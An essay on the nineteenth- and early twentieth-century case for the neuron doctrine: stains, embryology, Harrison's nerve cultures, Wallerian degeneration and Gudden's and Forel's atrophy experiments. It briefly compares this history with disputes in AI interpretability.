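# The Case for Separate Nerve Cells before Electron Microscopy, and the Parallel with AI Interpretability

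## What was in dispute, and why the light microscope could not settle it

The neuron doctrine is the view that the nervous system consists of separate cells, which touch or nearly touch one another but do not fuse. The rival reticular theory held that nerve cells, or at least their fibers, join into one continuous network. In the 1870s many of Europe's leading anatomists held some form of the reticular theory. Between 1886 and the early 1950s most of the field moved to the neuron doctrine, although no instrument in those years could show the gap between one nerve cell and the next. The case rested on indirect evidence: how nerve cells grow in embryos, what happens to them after injury, what stains reveal, what shapes they have, and how reflexes behave.

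A nerve cell, or neuron, has a body that contains the nucleus, and two kinds of extension grow from that body. Dendrites branch like a tree and receive signals. The axon is a single fiber that carries signals away, over a fraction of a millimeter in some cells and about a meter in those that serve the human foot. Older authors called the dendrites "protoplasmic processes" and the axon the "axis cylinder" or "nervous prolongation". *The Original Histological Slides of Camillo Golgi and His Discoveries* (Bentivoglio, Cotrufo and colleagues, 2019) dates "dendrite" to 1889 and "axon" to 1896, by which time the dispute was well under way.

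### Cell theory and the doubtful case of nerve

Robert Hooke used the word "cell" in 1665 for the small compartments he saw in cork. The general theory is usually credited to Matthias Schleiden and Theodor Schwann, who proposed in 1838 and 1839 that all plant and animal tissues consist of cells, each with its own nucleus (Brown, Bligh and Garden, 2021, *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb*). Robert Remak and Rudolf Virchow developed the idea over the next twenty years. Yet, as Bentivoglio and colleagues point out, nobody clearly applied it to the fine structure of the nervous system.

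Nerve cells were hard to study partly because of their shape. A microscopist can see all of a compact skin cell at once, but most of a nerve cell's substance may lie in its fibers, far from the nucleus. The stains of the time colored only the cell body and the nearest stretches of axon and dendrite. As DeFelipe (2025) describes in *Cajal and the discovery of the Golgi method*, anatomists could not follow a thin axon along its course or see its final branches. They therefore could not tell where a nerve cell ended.

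Anatomists also already knew of a tissue that did not divide neatly into cells. A muscle fiber has many nuclei inside one mass of cell substance, and *The discovery of the growth cone and its influence* traces the idea of a continuous nerve network partly to that finding. Someone could accept cell theory in general and still think that nerve, like muscle, was an exception.

Otto Deiters drew the best early picture of a whole nerve cell, published in 1865 after his death. He used a needle under the microscope to tease single cells out of the spinal cord of an ox. He drew one straight, unbranched process (the axon), several branching ones, and fine fibers that seemed to come off the branches. But the needle broke each cell away from its surroundings, so the drawings could not show what the torn ends had been attached to.

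### Three versions of the network

"Reticular theory" refers to several positions that contradict one another on points of anatomy. They share the idea, common in the mid-nineteenth century, that nerve cells fuse with each other. *The influence of James and Darwin on Cajal and his research* compares the fused cells to the pieces of a tubing system.

Joseph von Gerlach, professor of anatomy at Erlangen, gave the theory its first full form in 1871 and 1872. In his version, the finest branches of the dendrites merge into a mesh, and axons arise either directly from a cell body or from the mesh. A signal could therefore leave a cell by its own axon or pass through its dendrites into the common network. Gerlach had introduced carmine and gold chloride as stains for nervous tissue, and he worked from what he saw with them. Bock (2013), in *Cajal, Golgi, Nansen, Schäfer and the Neuron Doctrine*,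 quotes an 1872 paper in which Gerlach reported a coarse mesh of fibers in the human cerebrum, visible at a magnification of only 60. But his stains did not bring out the thinnest dendrite branches, which were supposed to form the fine mesh. Bock nonetheless thinks the reticularists were reasonable, because they described what their slides looked like and their tools were inadequate.

Camillo Golgi, an Italian physician who invented a much better stain in 1873, rejected Gerlach's network. He followed dendrites to their tips and found that they ended freely, many of them at the surface of the brain and some against the wall of a blood vessel. He concluded that dendrites help to feed the cell, though he allowed that they might also share in its nervous function. His own network lay among the axons. In *The neuron doctrine*, his Nobel lecture, Golgi (1906) distinguished two types of nerve cell.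 In the first, the axon gives off side branches but remains a recognizable fiber and usually runs on into a nerve or the white matter. In the second, the axon divides repeatedly until it can no longer be followed as a single fiber. He called his network the diffuse nerve network and regarded it as an organ in its own right. It consisted of the side branches of the first type, the divided axons of the second and the fine endings of incoming fibers. In the spinal cord, he thought, a motor fiber comes straight from a cell, while a sensory fiber breaks up in the network and reaches cells only through it.

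Later researchers looked inside the cells. Stephan Apáthy, working mainly on worms, reported that fine threads called neurofibrils pass from one nerve cell into another. If so, these threads formed a continuous network, whatever the outlines of the cells. Golgi admired the preparations and acknowledged that the result, if general, would destroy the neuron theory, but he saw no reason to extend it from worms to vertebrates. Gerlach's idea also still had some support. In 1893 Aleksander Dogiel drew two cells of the human retina joined by a thick shared dendrite.

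Showing that dendrites end freely counts against Gerlach and Dogiel but not against Golgi, who was the first to argue that they do. To refute Golgi, an opponent had to show how the finest axon branches end, and those are the hardest parts of the tissue to see.

### How far apart the two sides were

Golgi's own lecture doesn't fully fit the usual story, in which he thought that nerve cells fuse and the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal thought that they only touch. Bock, for example, writes that reticularists like Golgi insisted that axons physically join one cell to another. In the lecture, Golgi did report that some fibers in the spinal cord connect to form a closed lattice. But he said that the filaments there were so fine and so closely interwoven that "it was no longer necessary to invoke a material connection" to explain how groups of cells work together. The fibers have no insulating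 sheath at that point and run side by side with frequent contacts, which he thought more than enough for an impulse to pass in any direction.

Cajal's view of the physical facts was not very different. In his treatise on the nervous system, which DeFelipe quotes, he argued that axons and dendrites end freely and that signals must therefore cross at places of "more or less intimate contact". Both men believed that a signal could pass between unfused fibers.

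Yet a few lines after dismissing the need for fusion, Golgi wrote that the network proves "the anatomical and functional continuity between nerve cells". These statements are hard to reconcile if "continuity" means that the substance of one cell runs into the next, but less so if he was mainly concerned with how the tissue acts. Golgi held that nerve cells work in large groups and that an impulse spreads through a region, whereas Cajal held that impulses follow definite routes from one cell to another.

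Golgi's drawings also support this. Raviola and Mazzarello (2011), in *The diffuse nervous network of Camillo Golgi*, compared the drawings he published between 1873 and 1885 with those in his Nobel lecture. In the early drawings, the axon branches of different cells in the cerebellum and the olfactory bulb are independent of each other. In the lecture, a web of branching and merging fibers fills a whole layer of the cerebellum. This most emphatic picture of fusion is poor evidence of what he had seen in the 1880s, because he presented it some twenty years after the original observations, in a talk intended to defend the theory.

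Scientists still disagreed about whether nerve tissue is continuous or made of separate cells. If it is continuous, an impulse's passage from cell to cell needs no special explanation. Separate cells would need some way to get the impulse across each border, and in the 1890s nobody knew what that was.

### What light could show

The physics of lenses put the border itself out of reach. A lens cannot bring light from a point back to a perfect point. It produces a small blurred disc, and when two points lie close enough together their discs merge. In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe worked out the smallest separation at which a microscope can still show two things as two:

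d = λ / (2 NA)

Here λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light, λ is about 550 nanometers (a nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter). The best oil-immersion lenses of the late 1880s had a numerical aperture of about 1.4, which gives a limit of about 200 nanometers.

The gap at a typical synapse, the junction where one nerve cell acts on another, is about 20 nanometers wide. DeFelipe gives a range of 10 to 20, from electron microscope work that began in the 1950s. The gap is a tenth of the light microscope's resolution limit or less. More magnification would not have helped, because it enlarges the blur too. Better glass would not have helped much either, because the numerical aperture cannot exceed the refractive index of the oil, about 1.5. To resolve 20 nanometers with the same lens, an anatomist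 would have needed light with a wavelength of 56 nanometers, far into the ultraviolet, which does not pass through glass.

Under the light microscope, contiguity (two cells touching) and continuity (their substance running together) looked the same. A fiber that stopped 20 nanometers short of a cell, one that pressed against it and one that merged with it would all appear as a dark line meeting a dark surface. Two competent, careful observers could therefore disagree about the same slide, one reporting contact and the other fusion.

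Golgi's stain did not change this limit, but it made individual nerve cells visible. Anatomists hardened a block of brain in potassium dichromate for between a day and several weeks, then soaked it in silver nitrate. Silver chromate fills some of the cells, including their fine branches, and turns them black against a pale yellow background. Only 1 to 5 percent of the cells take the stain, according to Bock, and why those cells do and their neighbors do not is still unknown. This selectivity makes the method useful, because if every cell turned black, a slice thick enough to contain a whole cell would be opaque. However, myelin, the fatty sheath around many axons, hinders the staining, and a black line that stops may mark the end of the fiber or only the end of the stain. Cajal took up the method in the late 1880s and drew conclusions from it that Golgi rejected. Parker (2018), in *Kuhnian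 revolutions in neuroscience*, points out that both camps relied on this stain, so its invention cannot by itself explain why one of them won.

Thick slices also made fibers hard to follow. Bentivoglio and colleagues examined 38 surviving slides from Golgi's laboratory and measured two of the sections at 150 to 200 micrometers, about twice the thickness Cajal used. At that depth, fibers on different levels cross in the field of view, and the observer has to refocus constantly to keep them apart. Bentivoglio's group thinks Golgi probably lost track of individual axons where bundles met. Drawing aids did not prevent mistakes either. Dogiel drew his picture of the joined retinal cells with a camera lucida, a device that lays the microscope image over the paper for tracing, and DeFelipe cites the drawing as proof that an observer could trace a mistake. Patience and thinner sections could reduce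 errors of this sort, but they could not overcome the 200-nanometer limit.

### Four claims inside one doctrine

When the Berlin anatomist Wilhelm Waldeyer coined the word "neuron" in an 1891 review, he described nerve units that were independent both anatomically and in their origin. Others soon added to the definition. Golgi, a hostile but careful reader, listed an embryological, an anatomical and a physiological claim, and placed under the physiological one the idea that each neuron is also a unit of nourishment. *The discovery of the growth cone and its influence* counts nourishment separately. That is the more useful division, because it leaves four claims with different tests:

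1. One cell of origin: a neuron and all its fibers develop from a single embryonic cell.
2. One cell in the adult: the body, dendrites and axon still form a single cell, whose substance does not run into any other.
3. One unit of survival after injury: the fibers depend on their own cell body to stay alive, and damage to one neuron stops at its borders.
4. One unit of function: each neuron receives signals and passes them on as an individual.

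Any of these claims could be true while another was false. Cells that begin apart may join later, and Golgi gave an example from the skin. Anatomists had until recently thought that the cells in one of its deeper layers were independent, but better methods revealed bundles of fibrils running from each cell to the next. Similarly, a fiber cut off from its cell body might die even if its far end had merged with a network, because the cut would still have removed its source of supply.

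Whether nerve cells act together is also a separate question from whether they are physically joined. In the dentate gyrus, a fold of tissue next to the hippocampus, Golgi described a layer of small cells whose axons break up in a shared zone, where incoming fibers also break up. He inferred that the whole layer acts as a group. It could do so even if every cell in it were anatomically separate.

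Only the claim about the adult cell depends directly on the 20-nanometer gap. A light microscope can easily show an embryonic nerve cell that has not yet grown a fiber, or a cluster of cells that shrinks after an injury, and a physiologist can time a reflex without a microscope. Such observations could test the other claims, but concluding from them that adult cells were separate required a further argument, which opponents could dispute.

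Researchers who study trained AI models also disagree about whether the units inside a network are single artificial neurons, patterns of activity spread across many of them, or something larger. The disagreement persists even though they can read every number in the network, while no anatomist could examine a brain that completely.

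## What embryos showed about where nerve fibers come from

In an adult brain the nerve fibers are already in place and tangled together, so an anatomist can only infer where they came from. Early embryos have no nerve fibers yet, so Wilhelm His, a Swiss anatomist at Leipzig, looked for the age at which fibers first appear and then followed them through older and older embryos.

By 1886 His had collected twelve human embryos, 2.15 to 24 millimeters long, which he estimated to be two to eight and a half weeks old. He cut them into thin sections and used ordinary stains rather than Golgi's. In one of the younger embryos, the nerves of a limb stopped halfway along it. In an older one, they had reached the base of the fingers but not the fingertips. The nerves seemed to be growing outward from the spinal cord.

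### From round cell to fiber

The brain and spinal cord start as a hollow tube. *Address Upon the Development of the Brain* (His, 1897) describes how nerve cells form in its wall. At first the wall contains two kinds of cell: tall ones that reach from the inner surface to the outer, and round "germinal cells" near the inner surface, many of them dividing. Some of the round cells then become pear-shaped, and the narrow end lengthens into a single fiber that grows toward the outer surface. His called a cell at this stage a neuroblast, and its fiber becomes the axon. The dendrites appear later and grow slowly.

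Some of the new fibers leave the tube and run to the muscles, while others stay inside its wall. Sensory fibers start outside the tube, in the spinal ganglia (clusters of nerve cells beside the spinal cord), the retina, or the lining of the nose. They grow inward to the tube and are only loosely attached to it at first.

This order of events was a problem for Gerlach's dendrite mesh, from which some axons were supposed to arise, because an axon that forms before its cell has any dendrites cannot have come from a mesh of dendrites. It was a smaller problem for Golgi's network of axon branches. If each axon grows out of one cell, and sensory axons begin some distance from the cord, those axons cannot be joined to the cord's cells at first. Fibers could fuse only after growing toward other cells. In 1886, His drew this conclusion. Garrison, Morton and Norman, in *An Interactive Annotated World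 Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, note that scholars generally regard his paper as the first clear statement that nerve cells in the brain might be independent units, although others had hinted at the idea before.

### Two rival accounts of the same nerves

In a young motor nerve, spindle-shaped cells lie pressed against the fibers along their whole length. In the adult, these cells form the fibers' sheath. They are now called Schwann cells, after Theodor Schwann, one of the founders of cell theory. An observer could trace the fibers back to nerve cells in the spinal cord but could also see Schwann cells beside them all the way along, so either kind of cell might have made the fibers.

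Schwann proposed in 1839 that the sheath cells make the nerve fiber. In this view, called the chain theory, a row of cells stretches from the spinal cord to the muscle. Each cell makes a length of fibril inside itself, much as an embryonic muscle cell makes its contractile threads. The lengths then join into one fiber, which attaches to a nerve cell in the cord, and the rest of the row becomes the sheath. Francis Balfour and Anton Dohrn defended versions of the theory later in the century. Apáthy, who had reported fibrils running from one nerve cell into another, supported it in 1897, and the German physiologist Albrecht Bethe did so in 1903. If they were right, many cells made each axon, and the neuron was not a single cell even when it first formed.

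In 1864 Victor Hensen, another German physiologist, proposed instead that embryonic cells never fully separate when they divide. He thought that fine bridges of living substance remain between them and link the whole embryo before any nerve is visible. The bridges that conduct impulses then turn into nerve fibers, and the unused ones disappear. Much of the theory's appeal was that fibers would not have to grow toward their targets, because the connections would exist from the beginning. A nerve fiber may end a long way from its cell, and Hensen's supporters asked how it could grow so far and always reach the right place.

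Harrison (1906) pointed out in *Further experiments on the development of peripheral nerves* that the two theories answer different questions. The chain theory concerns whether one cell or many make a fiber, while Hensen's concerns whether the fiber is connected at both ends from the start or only later. Someone could therefore reject the chain theory and still believe that nerve cells had never been separate from one another. The two theories are easy to confuse, and Tamariz and Varela-Echavarría (2015), in *The discovery of the growth cone and its influence*, attach the chain theory's other name, "catenary", to Hensen.

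Ordinary specimens gave His a good deal of support. The American anatomist Charles Bardeen dissected nerves out of pig embryos eight millimeters long. In *The growth and histogenesis of the cerebro-spinal nerves in mammals*, Bardeen (1903) reported following single fibers and small bundles for nearly half a millimeter without meeting a sheath cell. He found fiber-producing cells in the ganglia and the spinal cord, but none in the nerve itself. He also followed the nerves to the muscles step by step and saw the two unite only at a fairly late stage, whereas Hensen's theory required a link from the beginning. Yet Bardeen could see how others had reached the opposite view, because sheath cells sometimes lay so close to the fibers that the two looked continuous, especially in lengthwise sections. Like the anatomists who studied adult brains, embryologists could not reliably tell contact from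 continuity.

### The growth cone

In 1890 Cajal found a more specific sign of growth. He used Golgi's stain on chick embryos because it works better on young fibers that have no myelin. In spinal cords from the third and fourth days of incubation, he saw that each axon growing from one side of the cord to the other ended in a small cone-shaped lump with short, thorny projections. He eventually named this the growth cone. Michael von Lenhossék, a Hungarian anatomist, also described the free ends of growing fibers in chick embryos that year, but he did not mention any special structure there.

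Golgi's stain can stop before a fiber ends, so the cone needed to be checked with another method. In his Nobel lecture, *The structure and connexions of neurons*, Ramón y Cajal (1906) described such a check using a newer stain, reduced silver nitrate, which colors the neurofibrils inside a nerve cell and leaves the rest pale. In chick embryos from about the sixtieth hour of incubation, it showed the fibrils running into the cone and ending there in a point like the tip of a paintbrush. The surrounding part of the cone, which Golgi's method had blackened, stayed clear. If the cone were only the place where Golgi's stain stopped, a stain that attaches to something else should not have stopped there too. Both methods use silver, so they might share some fault, but a failure of staining would not easily explain the cone's distinctive shape.

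A free tip is hard to reconcile with the chain theory. If a row of cells builds the fiber in separate lengths, a half-finished fiber should have gaps, and its far end should lie inside one of the cells. Cajal saw unbroken threads in motor and sensory nerves as early as the second day of incubation. Sheath cells appeared around them only on the fourth day, and the finest outer branches ended freely with no such cells nearby. He also pointed out that the long pathways inside the brain and spinal cord form without any Schwann cells, which the chain theory could not explain.

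Hensen's theory was harder to refute. If a complete bridge exists before the nerve appears, nothing has to travel along it and there should be no tip. But a supporter could reply that the "tip" only marked how far the bridge had changed into nerve, and that the rest of the bridge might continue beyond it, too fine or too pale to see. The same reply could explain the nerves that His had found stopping halfway along a limb.

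Hans Held, a German anatomist, took a middle position in 1906. He agreed that the fiber grows out from its nerve cell, but argued that it can grow only into bridges that other cells have already made. In his drawings, the tip of the fiber splits into fine filaments, which he took to be those bridges. Cajal used the same methods on similar tissue and found that the cone at the fiber's tip always lay outside other cells. In *Embryonic Transplantation and Development of the Nervous System* (1908), Harrison doubted that such preparations could settle the matter. Preservation might have created some of the bridges, and any real ones were too fine for anyone to tell whether a nerve fiber had grown inside them or wound between them. Held also gave up much of what Hensen had claimed. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, Harrison argued in 1910 that Held's version refuted Hensen's theory.

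### Why Golgi was not convinced

Golgi discussed the embryos at some length in his lecture of December 1906 and questioned how much anyone could infer from outgrowth. His doubts did not rest on the chain theory. Aldo Perroncito, who worked in Golgi's laboratory, had found that when a cut nerve regrows, the new fibers come from old ones and not from chains of cells. Golgi accepted this, and he thought the evidence that several cells combine to make one nerve cell was "hardly conclusive".

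One doubt concerned the stains. Wilhelm His had relied on ordinary ones, whereas Golgi's black stain revealed surprisingly complicated structures in a chick embryo only four days old. Golgi suggested that perhaps anatomists thought the neuroblasts were independent "only because we cannot prove that more intimate connections do exist". No one had ruled out that the neuroblasts were connected from the beginning.

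Golgi also recognized that evidence that fibers come from the central nervous system does not show that each fiber comes from one cell, though his opponents tended to join the two claims. He thought fibers in the brain and spinal cord were linked through their side branches in a very complicated way, so a fiber might grow out of the center without belonging to any single cell there.

Finally, Golgi used his example of the skin cells to argue that nerve cells might be joined in the adult even if His was right that they were separate in the embryo.

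The possibility of hidden connections was especially hard to dismiss because whenever one stain failed to show a connection, a better one might still succeed. In his own lecture the next day, Ramón y Cajal conceded that some future stain might show finer links between neurons that seemed only to touch. To get further, someone had to grow a nerve fiber where no earlier connection could have existed.

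### Removing one kind of cell at a time

Ross Harrison, an American embryologist then at Johns Hopkins University, had already decided that more sections of normal embryos would never persuade everyone. By his account, opinion in the years before 1908 was moving toward Hensen, but each theory of the nerve fiber had distinguished supporters. He turned to surgery, operating on frog embryos when they were about three millimeters long and had not yet formed any nerves, and later checked which nerves had developed.

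Harrison tested the chain theory by removing the sheath cells. He cut away the ganglion crest, a band of tissue along the embryo's back that produces both these cells and the sensory ganglia. In some experiments he also joined two of the wounded embryos back to back to limit regrowth. The motor nerves still developed as naked fibers, and many reached the muscles near the middle of the belly, as far as they do in a normal animal.

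Harrison then tried the reverse, cutting out the lower half of the spinal cord, which contains the motor nerve cells, and leaving the source of the sheath cells in place. He reported ten cases, counting each side of an animal separately. In seven, the belly wall had sensory nerves but no motor ones, although in at least one of these, sheath cells lay very close to where the motor branches should have begun. Two cases had a few motor nerves, but there he had removed the motor cells less completely. The last had no nerves of either kind, which he blamed on poor healing. He acknowledged that a negative result like this needed more cases. Together, the operations showed that nerve cells could make fibers without sheath cells, and suggested that sheath cells could not make fibers alone.

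Other operations made fibers grow where Hensen's bridges were unlikely to be. When Harrison removed the spinal cord behind the brain, loose embryonic tissue filled the space. Fibers from the brain that would normally have run down inside the cord grew through this tissue instead, crossing six to eight body segments. He also planted pieces of spinal cord under the skin of the belly. Nerves grew out of them in various directions without following the normal routes.

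Hermann Braus, a German anatomist, had experimental evidence for Hensen's view. He raised tadpoles without a central nervous system, took their nerveless limb buds, and grafted them onto normal animals. No nerves developed in the grafts. Braus inferred that a normal limb contains some structure that helps to build its nerves, and that this structure is lost if the limb is cut off from the nervous system for too long. Harrison repeated the experiment on wood frogs and toads and usually found normally arranged nerves in the grafted limbs, whether or not the donor had nerves. Braus's result was therefore not general and could not support his inference.

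But in all these animals the fibers had grown through living tissue, and Harrison recognized that the tissue might have supplied part of their material. One specimen had seemed to avoid this problem, because a nerve from a transplanted cluster of cells ran freely across the body cavity. In 1906 Harrison thought that this nerve could not possibly have followed existing bridges. Two years later he was less sure, because the walls of the cavity had probably still been touching at the time of the transplant, so the nerve might not have crossed open fluid.

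### Nerve fibers in a drop of lymph

Harrison solved this by taking the tissue out of the embryo. He first tried to grow it in salt solutions and failed. He suspected that a growing fiber might need something solid to grow on, so he chose lymph, the clear fluid that drains from the tissues, because it clots. The clot also contains fine threads of fibrin, which might offer a fiber the same mechanical support as Held's bridges, but they were not living cells and could not turn into nerve.

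In *Observations on the living developing nerve fiber* (1907), Harrison described cutting a piece of the future spinal cord from a three-millimeter frog embryo, at a stage when it consists of rounded cells without fibers. With a fine pipette he moved the piece to a drop of fresh lymph on a thin glass cover slip, where the lymph clotted and held the tissue in place. He then placed the cover slip upside down over a hollowed slide, so that the drop hung inside the hollow, and sealed the edge with paraffin. He could examine the tissue under a high-power microscope at any time. It usually lived for about a week, though some pieces lived for nearly four weeks.

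Within a few days, many of the pieces had sent fibers into the clot. The fibers were 1.5 to 3 micrometers thick and up to 0.2 millimeters long. Each had a swollen end with fine filaments that formed, branched and changed so fast that Harrison had trouble drawing them. The end moved like an amoeba, and as it crept forward it drew the fiber out behind it. One fiber lengthened by almost 20 micrometers in 25 minutes, and another by just over 25 micrometers in 50 minutes. At the faster rate, a fiber would take a little over four hours to reach the greatest length he recorded, which helps to explain why most fibers had nearly finished growing by the time he saw them.

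Harrison watched the tip of a living fiber move, whereas Cajal had inferred the movement from the shape of the cone in dead tissue. The growing end was easily visible under Harrison's microscope, because even the thinnest of these fibers was about seven times as wide as the smallest separation a light microscope can resolve.

He also checked that the fibers were nerve fibers. Pieces of developing muscle, yolk tissue, belly skin and notochord (the rod that stiffens an early embryo's back) produced nothing similar under the same conditions, though their cells did move a little. In sections of normal frog embryos of a suitable age, he found young nerves with the same swollen, branching ends. This comparison mattered because an isolated cell might do something in a drop of lymph that it never does in an animal.

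Harrison could not make good permanent specimens from his delicate cultures because preserving fluid tore them. In a further experiment, he instead removed a stretch of spinal cord four or five segments long from a living embryo and replaced it with a small cylinder of clotted blood or lymph. When he cut sections two to four days later, naked axons from the brain and the front of the cord had grown a considerable distance into the clot.

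Harrison's full account appeared in 1910 as a sixty-page paper, *The outgrowth of the nerve fibre as a mode of protoplasmic movement*. *Historical Bibliography* lists it as the proof of outgrowth that made tissue culture possible, and biologists later used the technique far beyond the study of nerves. The finding also entered textbooks, and *The development of the chick* (1919) calls it "an invariable rule" that the axon of a neuroblast in the spinal cord grows to its final ending without any addition from other cells.

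The cultures also answered part of Golgi's argument. A fiber growing into a clot of lymph has no living bridge to follow, visible or invisible, so outgrowth does not depend on an earlier connection with the target. This does not strictly prove that neighboring neuroblasts have no fine links to each other at the start, and one of Harrison's own drawings shows a pair of "twin cells" with a strand of clear protoplasm between them. But even if such links exist, a fiber can form without them. In several cultures from the gill region, which supplies some of the nerve cells of the head, Harrison saw a fiber arise from an individual cell. This directly supported the view that each fiber comes from a single cell, although in many other cultures the fiber emerged from a clump and he could not identify its source.

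### After the fiber arrives

Hensen's supporters could still fairly ask how a growing fiber finds its target, which nobody yet knew. Cajal had suggested that the target gives off chemicals that attract the fiber. Harrison tested for attraction by putting scraps of muscle or skin into some of his cultures, but got no definite result. He did show that a fiber may have less distance to cross than the finished nerve suggests. In a tadpole, a long nerve runs from the head to sense organs along the body and tail. When its first fibers form, the nerve cells and the future sense organs are practically touching, and the fibers have to cross less than the width of one cell. The sense organs then move toward the tip of the tail and draw the nerve out with them. Harrison thought Hensen had been right that, in such cases, the connection forms very early and the long path comes later. Even in these cases,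 though, there is a brief period before the connection exists.

These findings did not answer Golgi's warning that the early independence of nerve cells might not last. Harrison had watched fibers begin to grow, but his reports don't describe one reaching another nerve cell. Some cultures contained spinal cord with developing muscle attached, and the muscle often twitched after two or three days, but the twitching could not show whether nerve and muscle had fused. Harrison's 1906 statement that an axon stays continuous with its own cell throughout life did not settle the dispute with Golgi, which was about the other end of the fiber.

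It was plausible that nerve cells started out separate and later fused at the points where they meet. Biologists eventually found that embryonic muscle cells fuse to form muscle fibers, which is why one fiber has many nuclei.

The work of His and Harrison nonetheless meant that supporters of the network theory had to show that an axon grew out, reached another cell, and then merged with it. They could no longer just say that the cells had always been continuous. Nobody had observed the merging in a living nerve cell. With a light microscope, an observer could follow a growth cone to the surface of the next cell, but could not see whether a gap 20 nanometers wide remained between them.

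## What injured nerves showed about the limits of a cell

If a growing fiber fused with the next cell it reached, the two would share one substance, and serious harm to one might spread to the other. Anatomists could test this without seeing the junction. They cut a nerve, waited days or weeks, and looked for the parts of the nervous system that had broken down. This damage was easy to see under a light microscope, and supporters of the neuron doctrine came to treat its edge as the edge of a cell.

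### Cut nerves in frogs and cats

Augustus Waller, an English physician, started with the frog's tongue, which is transparent enough to show its nerves under the microscope. Two pairs of nerves supply it. The glossopharyngeal nerves come from the brain and mainly serve taste, while the hypoglossal nerves come from the top of the spinal cord and work the muscles. In *Experiments on the Section of the Glossopharyngeal and Hypoglossal Nerves of the Frog* (1850), Waller reported that frogs usually died within days or weeks if he cut both glossopharyngeal nerves. He therefore cut only one, which also left the other half of the tongue healthy for comparison.

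For two or three days the fibers beyond the cut looked normal. By about the fourth day their contents had turned cloudy, and by the sixth they had curdled into separate lumps. After twenty days only rows of dark granules remained, each about a thousandth of a millimeter across. If the nerve had not rejoined, Waller could still find the granules more than five months later. The tongue's other nerves stayed healthy.

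Anatomists now use the name Wallerian degeneration for the breakdown of the part of a nerve fiber that has been cut off from its cell body. *The concept of tissue regeneration* (Barbara, 2022) recounts that German anatomists had described it about ten years before Waller, and that a reviewer for the Royal Society made him cite them. In 1850, Waller wrote of fibers separated from the brain or spinal cord, without mentioning cell bodies, and he attributed the breakdown to "a few days' inactivity".

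Waller reached a better explanation by cutting nerves close to the spinal cord. Each spinal nerve joins the cord by two roots, a front one that carries motor fibers out and a back one that carries sensory fibers in. The back root has a cluster of nerve cells on it, called the spinal ganglion, and Waller could cut on either side of it. Timashev, in *On the Question of Centrifugal Fibers in the Posterior Roots of the Spinal Cord*, describes an 1852 experiment in which Waller cut the back root of the second neck nerve in cats, between the ganglion and the cord, and examined it 10 to 15 days later.

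Waller summarized the results in an 1856 paper, *Anatomical and physiological observations on the organ of vision*. When he cut the nerve beyond the ganglion, the outer part broke down and the part still attached to the ganglion stayed intact. When he cut between the ganglion and the cord, the short piece attached to the cord broke down, while everything still attached to the ganglion survived, including the long branches that run out into the body. So the connection to the cord could not be what kept a sensory fiber alive. Waller concluded that the ganglion is "the centre of the nutritive power" of its fibers. Barbara adds that his experiments on the front roots pointed to the motor nerve cells inside the cord as playing the same role for motor fibers.

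These results were also evidence against inactivity as the cause. When a nerve is cut between the ganglion and the skin, the part still attached to the ganglion no longer receives signals from the skin, yet it does not break down.

Still, Waller had shown only that the fibers depend on the ganglion, which contains many cells. His rule may also have had exceptions. According to Timashev, later anatomists disagreed about whether some fibers in the back root run outward from the cord. By 1900, supporters of the neuron doctrine had nonetheless restated the rule in terms of single cells. *Progress in Medicine* (1900), a summary of lectures by the British neurologist Frederick Mott, credits Waller with finding that any part of a nerve degenerates once separated from its "cell of origin".

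Biologists no longer think that the severed fiber starves. In one strain of mice, cut fibers break down much later than usual. *Histopathological Changes of the Corticospinal Tract Following Hemorrhagic and Ischemic Stroke* explains that this discovery revealed the breakdown to be an active, programmed process, similar to the orderly death of a whole cell. The new explanation does not change the earlier finding that the part of the fiber cut off from its cell body dies.

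### Missing cells in newborn animals

Waller could find the source of sensory fibers because their ganglia lie outside the spinal cord, where he could cut the fibers on either side of them. The cells that control the facial muscles are buried in the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. In an adult animal, cutting the facial nerve destroys the fibers beyond the cut but mostly spares what lies on the brain's side, so an anatomist cannot easily tell which cells the nerve came from.

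The German psychiatrist Bernhard von Gudden found that in newborn animals those cells disappear. He had begun removing the eyes of young rabbits by 1849, without knowing of Waller's work, but did not publish his method until 1870. The American neurologist Edward Seguin describes the procedure in *Gudden's Atrophy Method* (1883). Gudden usually operated on the second or third day of life and preferred rabbits, which are born at an early stage of development. After cutting a nerve, he gripped the end nearer the brain with forceps and pulled it out of its channel in the skull. He returned the animal to its mother for six to twelve weeks, then hardened the brain and cut it into a series of thin sections.

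When Gudden removed a facial nerve in this way, its path through the brainstem disappeared, and so did its nucleus (here, a cluster of nerve cells, not the nucleus inside a single cell). Healthy tissue from nearby had partly filled the space. The missing part was easy to see because there was none of the scarring or debris that made diseased human brains hard to interpret.

Anatomists used the method mainly to trace pathways. They destroyed a nerve or a region of the brain, noted which cells were later missing, and inferred that those cells had sent their fibers there. *Historical trends in neuroanatomical tract-tracing techniques* reports that the thalamus, a large group of nuclei deeper in the brain, shrank severely after Gudden removed the cerebral cortex. Constantin von Monakow then confirmed under the microscope that the thalamic nerve cells had wasted. But tracing by cell loss does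 not always give consistent results, according to the same review.

Seguin admired the method but noticed a weakness. The forceps pulled out so much of the nerve that some axons had probably snapped deep inside the brain. Direct injury might therefore partly explain the missing nucleus, and nobody had yet examined the early stages of the loss to check.

### The facial nerve of a guinea pig

Auguste Forel, a Swiss psychiatrist and ant expert, worked in Gudden's laboratory in Munich in the 1870s. In 1879 he became director of the Burghölzli asylum in Zurich, where he set up a laboratory and studied the origins of the cranial nerves in rodents. *Auguste Forel on Ants and Neurology* (Parent, 2003) describes an experiment that Forel published in 1887. He cut a guinea pig's facial nerve outside the brain and later compared the animal's facial nucleus with that of a normal guinea pig. His drawings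 show that many of the cell bodies had disappeared, along with their fibers.

The loss was limited to that small area of the brainstem. Forel found that other motor nerves of the head each had their own small area of loss. Because he cut the nerve away from the brain, Seguin's worry about axons snapping inside the brain applies less to this experiment than to Gudden's.

Forel combined this result with what he had seen in tissue stained by Golgi's method. He concluded that the supposed fiber networks were "nothing but the processes of single ganglion cells", whose branches intertwine closely but never merge. A signal would therefore have to pass from one cell to another by contact, an idea that became known as Forel's contact theory. For example, optic fibers branch in the lateral geniculate body, a relay station between the eye and the visual cortex, and he supposed that they pass on their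 signals there "without direct continuity but solely through intimate contiguity". Something similar already seemed to happen in muscle, where a nerve fiber makes a muscle fiber contract without merging with it.

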